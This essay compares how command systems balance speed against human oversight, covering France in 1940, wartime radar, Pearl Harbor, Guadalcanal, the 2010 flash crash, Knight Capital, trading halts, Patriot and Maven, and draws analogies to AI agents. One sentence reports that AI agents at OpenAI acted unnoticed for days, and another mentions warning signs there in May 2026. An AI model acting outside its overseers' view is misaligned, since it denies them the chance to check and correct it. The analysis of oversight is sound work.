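Intersec (2024) argues that the French lacked reserves rather than speed. Gamelin had sent the Seventh Army, which had been in reserve near Reims, towards Breda in the Netherlands. On 15 May Édouard Daladier, the war minister, told him to counter-attack as in 1918, and Gamelin replied that he had nothing to do it with. By then a quicker decision in Paris would probably have achieved little. The argument does not apply to the night of 13 May, when Lafontaine already had his troops, or to the next day, when Flavigny had his. Gamelin also sent his reserve so far north partly because he expected enough warning of an attack anywhere else.

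A text from the French Defence Ministry entirely rejects the usual view that doctrine was to blame for the defeat of 1940. Passmore, who is more moderate, accepts that French infantry was no match for the Germans on the Meuse. But he shows that some French units patrolled and ambushed well during the winter before the invasion, and argues that the defeat has distorted how historians read the doctrine.

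Frieser's evidence is the hardest to reconcile with an explanation based on pace, because it shows that German generals misjudged the pace too. He found no settled German doctrine of fast war. MilPub (2010) quotes his view that the extraordinary methods of May 1940 came from one demand, to reach the Meuse in three days, and that staff officers turned them into a system only afterwards. Guderian recalled in his memoirs that at a war game in February 1940 he had proposed crossing the river on the fifth day. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, called the idea senseless and thought a proper attack impossible before the ninth or tenth day. Guderian had reasons to make his superiors look slow, but Halder's figure is close to the French estimate.

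*The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988) describes how a series of such games that winter persuaded Halder to move the main attack to the Ardennes. Both armies had therefore tested the route in exercises, but the French mostly kept their plan while the Germans rewrote theirs.

The German command also tried to slow the advance once the attack had worked. According to Weapons and Warfare, General Ewald von Kleist, Guderian's immediate superior, wanted him to stop on 15 May and consolidate the bridgehead. Kleist gave way only after a heated argument. Two days later he halted Guderian again. Guderian offered to resign, then got permission for a "reconnaissance in force", which he used to keep advancing. On 24 May Hitler and his generals stopped the tanks short of Dunkirk, and the Allies evacuated more than 330,000 soldiers from the port.

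Both sides had slow headquarters, so that alone did not lose France the campaign. German commanders at the front could act before their headquarters caught up, while French commanders mostly waited for theirs. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues against Frieser that the campaign was high-tempo war whether or not anyone had planned it that way.

In the terms used for AI agents, the French underused their tanks and the Germans came close to misusing theirs, because Guderian took risks that his superiors could not check or stop in time. When he turned west, he left one tank division and an infantry regiment to guard the bridgehead. According to the account of the planned counter-attack, he would hardly have taken that risk if he had known how large a French force was gathering south of Stonne. The French were too slow to take advantage.

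The victory then led the Germans to misjudge the pace of war themselves. Doughty writes that they did not study the campaign rigorously, and in June 1941 they invaded the Soviet Union expecting to win as quickly as they had in France.

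## Radar in the Second World War: one device, three command systems

The French generals at Sedan got their news late, and some of it was false. Radar could give commanders earlier and better news. A radar set sends out radio waves and times the echoes, so its operators can find aircraft or ships in darkness or cloud, and much farther away than the eye can see. Britain's Fighter Command, the US Army in Hawaii and the US Navy in the Solomon Islands all had working radar at their first big test. Only the British had settled beforehand who would interpret the readings and who could send out forces in response.

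Their equipment was similar, but the British and Army sets stood on land and searched for aircraft, while the Navy's were on moving ships, often close to islands whose echoes could hide an enemy.

### Fighter Command, 1940

Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that defended Britain against bombers, linked radar stations to pilots through a network of telephone lines and map rooms. It called this network the *Dowding system*, after its commander, Hugh Dowding. During the Battle of Britain, in the summer of 1940, a report passed through the system in five steps.

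1. Operators at a coastal radar station noticed an echo and telephoned its distance, direction and estimated size to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, outside London. The stations, known as Chain Home, could detect aircraft about 100 miles away.
2. The filter room worked out where the raid was. A station usually measured distance to within about a mile, but its direction could be wrong by up to 12 degrees, or some 20 miles at full range. The staff therefore drew an arc for the distance from each of two neighbouring stations and placed the raid where the arcs crossed. They also removed duplicate reports and checked the track against known British flights.
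3. They telephoned the corrected track to several operations rooms, where staff moved markers across large maps. The markers' colours matched five-minute segments on the clock, so a controller could see how old each position was.
4. The controller of the group defending that part of the country decided which squadrons to send.
5. A sector controller, responsible for a smaller area, ordered those squadrons up and steered them by radio. Once the squadron leader saw the enemy, he took command of the fight.

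Chain Home faced the sea, so volunteers with binoculars tracked the raid after it crossed the coast.

Accounts of the battle usually put the time from a radar sighting to a marker on a sector's map at about four minutes, in which a raid flying at 180 miles an hour would cover 12 miles. If first seen 100 miles away, the raid would arrive after 33 minutes. Allowing four minutes for the reports and, say, 15 for the fighters to take off and climb, the controllers had 14 minutes to decide. If the reports had taken 20 minutes, the fighters would have been too late even if the controllers had decided instantly. The real margin was often smaller, because many German airfields were much closer than 100 miles.

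The British had worked on the problem long before the war. In 1918 an artillery captain proposed showing air raids on a large horizontal map. From 1936 the air force practised guiding fighters towards mock bombers, at first without radar stations to supply the positions. Tests showed that information could be out of date before it reached the pilots, and the system developed from attempts to reduce this delay. The Chain Home radar network began operating in 1938, and builders finished the underground operations room for south-east England in August 1939, days before the war.

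Even so, the system failed badly at first. On 6 September 1939 British squadrons took off in response to a false alarm, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing a pilot. The air force then had about ten months to improve the system before the main German attack.

Instead of approving each interception himself, Dowding divided authority among people who each had the information for one decision. In the terms used for AI agents, he had replaced prior approval with standing authority. Filter room staff decided what a radar reading meant, the group controller whether to respond, and the sector controller how to bring the fighters into position. The controllers could therefore use the warning that radar gave them, though other things also helped Britain, including the short range of the German fighters and the fact that British pilots who baled out usually landed in friendly territory.

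### Opana, 7 December 1941

The US Army had officers in Hawaii who knew the British method. In April 1941 Major Kenneth Bergquist returned there from a school near New York that taught air defence as American officers had learned it in England. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist* records that he wrote a report on what Hawaii needed, never saw it again, and was soon back with his fighter squadron. That summer he began building a small information centre in a basement on his own initiative. When he requested headsets, Air Force headquarters in Hawaii asked what authority he had to set it up.

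A larger centre opened in November at Fort Shafter, near Honolulu, but only for practice. It needed officers from the Navy, the bomber force and other services who knew where their own aircraft were, so that it could tell friendly planes from enemy ones. Bergquist asked for them at a meeting on 24 November. A bomber general's usual reply was that they "couldn't be spared", and none had arrived by 7 December. The Air Corps and the Signal Corps had also argued over who should set up the radar stations, which Bergquist thought lost them about a month.

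The radar itself was in better shape. The Army had five mobile sets on Oahu, and Bergquist judged their operators fairly well trained. Headquarters had ordered the stations to run only from 4 to 7 a.m., which roughly matched the local defence plan. According to the Roberts Commission (1942), the first official inquiry, that plan expected any air attack to come at dawn. The operators thought of these as practice hours.

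On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two privates at Opana, near Oahu's northern tip, kept their radar set on after 7 a.m. because one of them wanted more practice.

| Time | Event | Minutes before the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Staff who mark aircraft positions at the information centre leave for breakfast | 50 |
| 7:02 | Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott detect a large group of aircraft about 137 miles to the north | 48 |
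| About 7:10 | Elliott calls the centre; nobody answers the direct line, so he tries the switchboard | 40 |
| 7:12 to 7:20 | Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, the only officer there, tells Lockard not to worry | 38 to 30 |
| About 7:40 | Echoes from the mountains hide the aircraft | 10 |
| 7:50 | Japanese aircraft attack Wheeler Field, the Army's fighter base | 0 |

Sources disagree about the time of the call. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* puts it at 7:06, with the aircraft 113 miles away. But it also gives their speed as 180 miles an hour, so they would have taken eight minutes to cover the 24 miles since the first sighting. That fits the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, in which Elliott told Congress that he and Lockard discussed the echo for seven or eight minutes before he called. Tyler remembered hearing from Opana at about 7:20. The Army therefore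 lost 30 to 38 minutes of warning after the report reached an officer, or 48 minutes counting from the first echo. The Roberts Commission put the start of the attack at about 7:55, which would add five minutes to each figure.

Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second turn at the centre, said in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler* that he did not know what his duties were. He had heard a radio station on his way to work before 4 a.m. and took it as a sign that American B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. Some B-17s were due that morning, so his guess was sensible. Fighter Command would have checked such a guess against its record of friendly flights, but the officers who could have done that for Tyler were not there, and he told no one about the report.

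The information then failed to get through a second time. Elliott and Lockard took their log of readings back to camp to show off how far away they had detected the aircraft, and learned there that Japan had attacked. The log showed the direction the aircraft had come from, and so roughly where to look for the Japanese carriers, but Elliott testified that nobody from outside his camp asked him about it that day. People at the edge of an organisation can see a signal that never reaches anyone able to act on it, as happened with the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026.

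Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* quotes the Army inquiry's finding that Tyler should bear the consequences of his "assumption of authority". But nobody had told Tyler what authority he had or whom to call, and no one else was there to question his answer.

It is uncertain how much a correct answer would have achieved. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period* describes how General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, received a war warning on 27 November and within an hour ordered an alert against sabotage only. He reported this to Washington and took the lack of objection as approval. Parking aircraft close together makes them easier to guard against saboteurs but also easier to bomb. Half an hour's warning would probably have been enough to man some guns and launch some fighters, but not to organise a full defence. The Roberts Commission concluded that the forces in Hawaii could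 have stopped the raid or greatly reduced its effects if their commanders had prepared in time.

Bergquist said that after the attack he "just had to snap my fingers" to get people. The liaison officers arrived within a day or two, and the centre was working fairly well after about a week. The doctrinal lag had lasted nearly eight months since his return from the school, but once senior officers wanted the missing work done, most of it took a few days.

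### Night battles off Guadalcanal, 1942

Many US Navy ships had radar when American marines landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, on 7 August 1942. The following night, Japanese cruisers and a destroyer slipped past radar-equipped ships watching the approaches near Savo Island and sank three American cruisers and an Australian one. *What the Navy Learned from Guadalcanal*, by the Navy historians Utz, Roland and Nasuti (2018), points out that the Allies thought the main danger was from aircraft. The Allied commander, Rear Admiral Victor Crutchley, had left with his flagship for a conference and had issued no battle plan. Savo is weak evidence that good radar readings failed to reach the people who needed them, because the ships on watch gave no useful warning.

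At Cape Esperance in October, Rear Admiral Norman Scott, who did not trust radar after Savo, had it switched off on his flagship. The cruiser *Helena*, which had a newer, better set, detected the Japanese and opened fire to great effect. Scott, who could not see the battle clearly, ordered his ships to cease fire and lost part of his advantage. Because he won, other officers concluded that ships should fight in a tight line and that radar was unreliable. Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan copied Scott's formation on the night of 12 November. His ships turned back a Japanese force, but both he and Scott were killed in the chaotic fight at close range.

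In *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works*, Hone (2017) argues that captains in these battles had enough information but could not put it together. By his account, they received reports from radar, lookouts and radio while commanding a ship under fire, became overwhelmed, and fought by what they could see and hear. In the terms used for AI agents, the ships had increased the flow of information without adding review capacity, since everything still went through one person.

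The last night battle, at Tassafaronga on 30 November, went wrong for a different reason. Rear Admiral Thomas Kinkaid had planned for his destroyers to attack with torpedoes on their own initiative while his cruisers fired from further away. Two days before the battle, Rear Admiral Carleton Wright replaced him. American radar found the Japanese first, and the leading destroyer, *Fletcher*, asked Wright for permission to launch torpedoes. Wright doubted that the range was short enough and took about four minutes to agree, by which time the best moment to fire had passed. The Americans sank one destroyer. Japanese torpedoes sank the cruiser *Northampton* and damaged three other cruisers.

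The radar reading had reached the destroyer's captain and Admiral Wright in time, but the captain was waiting for Wright's approval. Hone argues that Wright hesitated because he hardly knew his subordinates. A better display on the flagship might have shortened the delay, but there would have been none if the destroyer captains had been allowed to decide for themselves, as Kinkaid had intended.

### The Combat Information Center

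In November 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered every ship to set up a *Combat Information Center* (CIC), where the crew would collect and assess all the ship's information about a battle. He explained what a centre had to do but left each crew to work out how.

*Fletcher* had already improvised one. On the night Callaghan died, the ship's second-in-command, Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room, watched the displays, told the captain what was happening and directed the weapons officers to their targets. Nimitz's staff brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to help turn this into a method, and by late 1943 he was running a school in the combat zone for captains and crews.

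The captain no longer built the picture of the battle himself. He still decided where to steer and when to fire, but he relied on a picture that others assembled in a dark room below. The Navy's magazine *CIC* (1945) shows 27 people in a model cruiser's centre. One of them, the evaluator, judged what the information meant and passed it to the captain with suggestions. The job needed an officer with battle experience, which many of the trained CIC officers lacked. Those on the aircraft carrier *Wasp* once included a meat salesman, a lawyer and a high school principal. Most large ships therefore made the second-in-command the evaluator. The magazine called this a stopgap, partly because such officers had little time to learn the work.

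Neither Hone nor Utz and colleagues name an officer who fought this, though captains might have been expected to resent it. Timothy Wolters's *Information at Sea* (2013), a history of command at sea, rejects the common view that the Navy's officers were stubbornly conservative, according to a review by the historian John Kuehn. Scott's distrust of radar is the nearest thing to resistance in these accounts, and what had happened at Savo gave him reason for it. The magazine mentions more ordinary obstacles, such as finding room for the equipment and finding people trained to use it.

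Ships compared their designs and reported what worked. Hone argues that this freedom let the Navy try many arrangements at once and find good ones quickly. Standard practice came later, with the opening of the school in 1943, standard plotting tables in roughly the last year of the war, and the U.S. Fleet's *CIC Manual* (1945) on 7 July 1945, about five weeks before Japan surrendered.

Nimitz let each ship arrange its own radar room, since differences there would not confuse other ships, but ships that fought together needed to interpret orders in the same way. At Guadalcanal, hastily assembled groups had gone into battle without a shared plan, so in June 1943 the fleet issued a common manual of tactics that allowed ships to join a new force at short notice.

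The results improved in 1943. After a victory that November, the destroyer commander Arleigh Burke reported that his information centres had worked without confusion, though he had reason to praise his own force. American torpedoes had also become deadlier, Burke had trained his captains in new tactics, and the common manual was in use, so we cannot tell from these battles how much each change contributed.

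### Other explanations

A single radar station detected the raid on Pearl Harbor, so a shortage of sets does not explain the failure there. More sets would have given Tyler more reports to misread. The Roberts Commission accepted that Hawaii lacked equipment but blamed commanders for not using what they had. A shortage explains more at Savo, because few ships carried the Navy's better search radar, which, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, had first gone to sea only in April 1942. But at Cape Esperance, *Helena* had the better set and Scott still misunderstood the battle.

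Poor training explains more. Tyler had little idea of his job, and Scott did not understand how much the sets differed, though Rear Admiral Willis Lee did. Two nights after Callaghan's death, before ships had formal information centres, Lee's flagship *Washington* used radar to direct its guns and fatally damaged a Japanese battleship. A commander who understood the device could do well without a new organisation, at least in one battle, but the Navy could not count on having an expert like Lee in every ship. Issuing instructions was not enough either, since the U.S. Fleet had published a guide, *The Tactical Use of Radar* (1942), five months before Savo. At Pearl Harbor the radar operators had training, but the information centre lacked trained staff because other services had not sent the people Bergquist wanted to train.

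Peacetime habits are the strongest rival explanation for Pearl Harbor. A country already at war would probably have kept the centre open after 7 a.m. and treated an unknown formation as hostile. During the Army inquiry, a general asked Bergquist whether a complete system would have helped if everyone had gone off duty at 7. Bergquist said it would not, but that a fully staffed centre would have been running day and night.

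Alertness and organisation were connected causes, because the low sense of danger was one reason no liaison officers came. The Army inquiry found that the commanders had named air attack as the main danger in their own plans, yet told investigators afterwards that the raid had surprised them. By the time of Savo, the US Navy had been at war for eight months.

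## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital in 2012

At Tassafaronga, a destroyer waited four minutes for an admiral's permission and missed its best moment to fire. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, gives a rate of 1,000 orders a second for automated trading. At that rate, a program could send 240,000 orders in four minutes. Nobody can approve orders one by one at that speed, so trading firms had already given up prior approval and instead chose a program's instructions in advance, let it trade, and had people watch the results.

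Brokers once handled each customer's order themselves, which gave them a chance to notice mistakes. As trading became electronic, hedge funds and other large customers began sending orders directly to the exchanges under their broker's identification code. This was faster and cheaper, and it kept their strategies private. Some brokers applied no checks to these orders, an arrangement traders called "naked" access. These brokers might not know what customers were trading in their name, although they were legally responsible for the trades.

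The SEC calculated that if a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and people take two minutes to notice, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their investigation of about half an hour of trading took nearly five months.

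Prices were already falling that day on worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling it protects a share portfolio against a fall in prices. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

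The firm had set its program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the firm had taken more than five hours to sell that many, because people had entered some of the orders by hand and the programs they used took account of price and time.

The instruction was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers, which was not true that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for long, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders doubled the volume by trading among themselves, the program would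 sell 9,000, even with no new buyers.

The E-Mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., when the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. The IFM (2011) says that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. The pause came at the day's lowest price. Buyers returned, and the E-Mini began to recover soon after trading resumed.

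CME Group, which owns the exchange, told Congress later that month that the pause had helped the recovery. The company had an interest in saying so, and one event is not enough to establish that prices would otherwise have kept falling. Its best evidence is that the share market, which had moved almost in step with the E-Mini until then, had no such pause and kept falling.

Automatic stops also did harm that afternoon. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to halt after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to do this, but many halted at once and some then withdrew. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped everyone together, these separate halts left the market open with few real buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some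 at a cent or less. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the extreme trades.

Waddell & Reed denied causing the fall. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm says that prices rose while it was still selling and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily. The joint report also says that the selling continued into the recovery. But an earlier, slower sale by the firm had caused no such crash, so the speed of the selling and the nervous market probably mattered more than the size of the sale. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel. Prosecutors said these orders had added to the pressure on 6 May.

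In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American financial advisers blamed the crash mainly on excessive reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study by the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, examined the exchange's detailed trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused it. They traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. Testing a program on those earlier days would therefore have taught a firm little about how the same behaviour would work in a falling market.

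### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost over $460 million because of one missed software update. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares already bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test Power Peg again.

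In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The programmers meant to delete Power Peg, and they reused its old activation setting to switch on the new code. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missing server.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Staff had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened. As at Opana, the warning arrived in time, but nobody was responsible for interpreting it.

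When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began sending orders without keeping track of what it had already traded. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

Knight's $460 million loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, though the final amount depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. The SEC does not say when staff identified the cause, but SMARS kept sending orders throughout the 45 minutes while they looked for it.

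Knight detected the problem quickly, because senior staff saw unusual positions building up at the opening, whereas AI agents at OpenAI have since acted unnoticed for days. But Knight's staff struggled to decide what to do. The positions were collecting in an account that held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace their origin. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted a service that handled at least 1% of American share trading.

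Knight's staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. The fault was in the old code, so undoing the latest change made matters worse, though it is a sensible first response to a new fault. The SEC does not say whether SMARS spread orders evenly among its servers, but if it did, the fix sent eight times as many incoming orders through the faulty code.

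Knight had a $2 million limit on the account's positions that could have helped, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. These arrangements depended on a person having time to notice a growing position, remember the limit and act on it.

Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If they grew steadily over 45 minutes, they rose by about $2.5 million a second and passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. At that rate, even a $200 million limit would have stopped SMARS after about 81 seconds. Knight would then have held 3% of its final positions, which suggests a loss of roughly $14 million.

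### The limits regulators introduced

Regulators brought in three kinds of preset limit after the flash crash.

| Limit | What triggers it | What happens | Position when Knight failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a single share | A move of 10% within five minutes | Trading in that share stops for five minutes | In use since June 2010 |
| Pre-trade check | An order that looks wrong or would exceed the broker's credit or capital limit | The broker's system blocks the order | Compulsory since 2011 |
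| Price band | An attempt to trade too far from the recent average price | No trade can take place outside the band; a pause may follow | Approved in May 2012, not yet in use |

The SEC's Market Access Rule ended naked access by requiring brokers to run checks themselves before an order reaches the exchange. It also required their chief executives to certify every year that the checks complied with the rule.

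Price bands replaced the single-share pauses, which one mistaken trade could set off, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The bands prevent such a trade. The band for most large companies is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share averaging $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

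Regulators could not have solved the problem by asking brokers for faster human approval. If a clerk needed five seconds to check an order, a program sending 1,000 orders a second would need 5,000 clerks. The clerks would probably have missed Knight's fault, because each order looked ordinary and only the total was wrong. Software can keep a running total and block new orders when that total gets too high.

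Some limits give people time to think. A five-minute pause lets traders find out why a price has moved. Brokers also use "soft blocks", which hold an unusual order until someone has reviewed it, and "hard blocks", which reject it. Soft blocks require prior approval for only a few orders, so reviewers have some chance of keeping up.

Only a limit on the firm's total position matched Knight's fault, because each kind of limit catches only what it measures. Knight capped the price of each order at 9.5% above or below the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders like the 212 that arrived before the opening, and it did not limit how many orders went out. Price bands would also have missed much of the damage. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight did more than a fifth of the trading and helped move the price by over 5%. In many of the others, Knight could have kept losing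 money while prices stayed within the bands.

### A rule that Knight broke for a year

The Market Access Rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight failed. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying, which was not what the rule required. Neither the chief executive nor the senior staff who had signed similar statements noticed the difference.

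Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. It had lost that much about every 70 seconds, on average, during the failure on 1 August. Knight lacked the pre-trade check that mattered, so its failure is not evidence that such checks don't work. It does show the weakness of a rule that relies on firms to anticipate their own failures.

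Other firms still have inadequate controls. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of findings by FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, describes firms that have no reasonable limits, set limits at unsuitable levels, exempt some types of order, or rely on another company's controls without understanding them. It gives no figures for how common these faults are.

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London office who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The other safeguard, a pop-up, depended on the trader reading its 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. The trader overrode it, and the rest of the order went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

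### Do halts spread trouble or attract it?

A trading halt in one market leaves related markets open. South Korea halted share trading for 20 minutes on 15 October 2026, after its main index had fallen by more than 8%. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) reports that American funds holding Korean shares can keep trading during such a halt, at prices that may drift from the value of the shares. This can also happen when prices rise. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) reports that Nasdaq-100 futures reached their 7% limit on 23 November, about ten minutes before shares opened. The news behind the rise was real, and shares rose sharply when trading opened.

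Trading halts are better at stopping mechanical failures than at changing investors' minds. In May 2010 little had happened to justify the fall, so a halt of a few seconds was enough for buyers to return. The Korean halt on 13 July 2026 followed new fighting between the United States and Iran. It was the seventh of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). In October the index closed 7.57% down, close to the level that had triggered the halt.

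A limit may also draw prices towards it, because investors rush to sell before trading stops for fear of being locked in. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reopened after the first halt, fell the remaining distance within minutes and closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The two thresholds were unusually close together, so the example is stronger evidence against that design than against halts in general.

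American price bands seem to have worked better. The exchanges' own LULD Plan Operating Committee reports in its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) that shares reached the edge of their band 97,195 times in 2025, and that only 11.1% of these cases led to a pause. In the rest, trading moved away from the edge within 15 seconds. This seems inconsistent with a strong magnet effect, though it doesn't show whether the band had attracted the price in the first place. Pauses rose from 8,787 in 2024 to 10,763 in 2025, and the committee saw no need to change the bands.

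Trading pauses worked badly on 24 August 2015, when a sharp fall at the opening caused more than 1,200 of them, many in the same shares and funds. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause, which should reduce repeated pauses, according to a commentary in Markets Media.

The next test is due on 6 December 2026, when the Nasdaq and NYSE Arca exchanges begin trading through the night, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets a price band of 20% for those hours, when there are usually fewer buyers and sellers. A share that ended the evening at $25 could trade between $20 and $30. If the price reaches either limit, staff at the exchange that lists the share will decide whether to halt trading, as there will be no automatic halt. Any halt will last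 until the night session ends at 4 a.m.

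## Military decision tools: Patriot, Maven and the AI-assisted headquarters

Exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the flash crash, and Knight Capital's separate trading failure cost it only money. A missile can't be recalled after it hits, so armed forces have a stronger reason than brokers to require a person to approve each action. But approval takes time, and their enemy gains from every delay.

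The US military has handled the conflict between speed and oversight in different ways. In 2003, the Patriot air defence system could fire unless its crew stopped it. The Maven Smart System, which American headquarters now use to choose targets, leaves approval to people but sends them proposals much faster than before.

### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot units track aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down with their own missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, almost certainly successfully. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

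In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only with an operator's prior approval, while in automatic mode it fires unless a supervising operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a war in which many enemy missiles arrived at once. In Iraq, nine enemy missiles arrived among 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

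The board estimated that about 60 units had, between them, millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If there were two million chances and the system made one fatal mistake in a million, it would shoot down two friendly aircraft despite being right 99.9999% of the time. Crews deciding whether to trust a particular shot needed to know what share of engagements hit friendly aircraft. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts two out of 11, or nearly one in five.

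The board also blamed the electronic system used to identify friendly aircraft, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and weak links between units, which could leave a crew to interpret its radar almost alone.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traced the trouble to its automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. They used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle every step, and the Army came out of the war trusting it too much. Hawley wrote a paper about the danger in 1992, but the Army went on to shorten training and put less experienced people in the crews.

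After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. They had crews keep their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending crews to prepare. In automatic mode, however, a launcher set to ready fires. There was no missile where the interceptor was heading, and it homed in on the F-18.

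An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who had not aborted the shot in time. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training taught them. Lieutenant Tyler had received similar treatment after Pearl Harbor.

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews needed permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile will often land before permission arrives. Within one campaign the Americans had gone from misusing Patriot to underusing it. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the new rule did no harm, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that it was still in place.

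The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley, who was less hopeful, argued that a badly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice, whatever its mode. He was no longer sure what training would adequately prepare a crew to supervise one. A general had described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still wanted to keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

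### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone video. The company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map and plays a part in choosing targets.

1. Algorithms mark objects that may be targets.
2. An analyst looks at a mark and, with a few clicks, turns it into an entry in a queue.
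3. The software suggests which unit and weapon could deal with it.
4. Officers in the chain of command approve or reject the request.
5. After the strike, analysts examine the damage and store their findings in the system.

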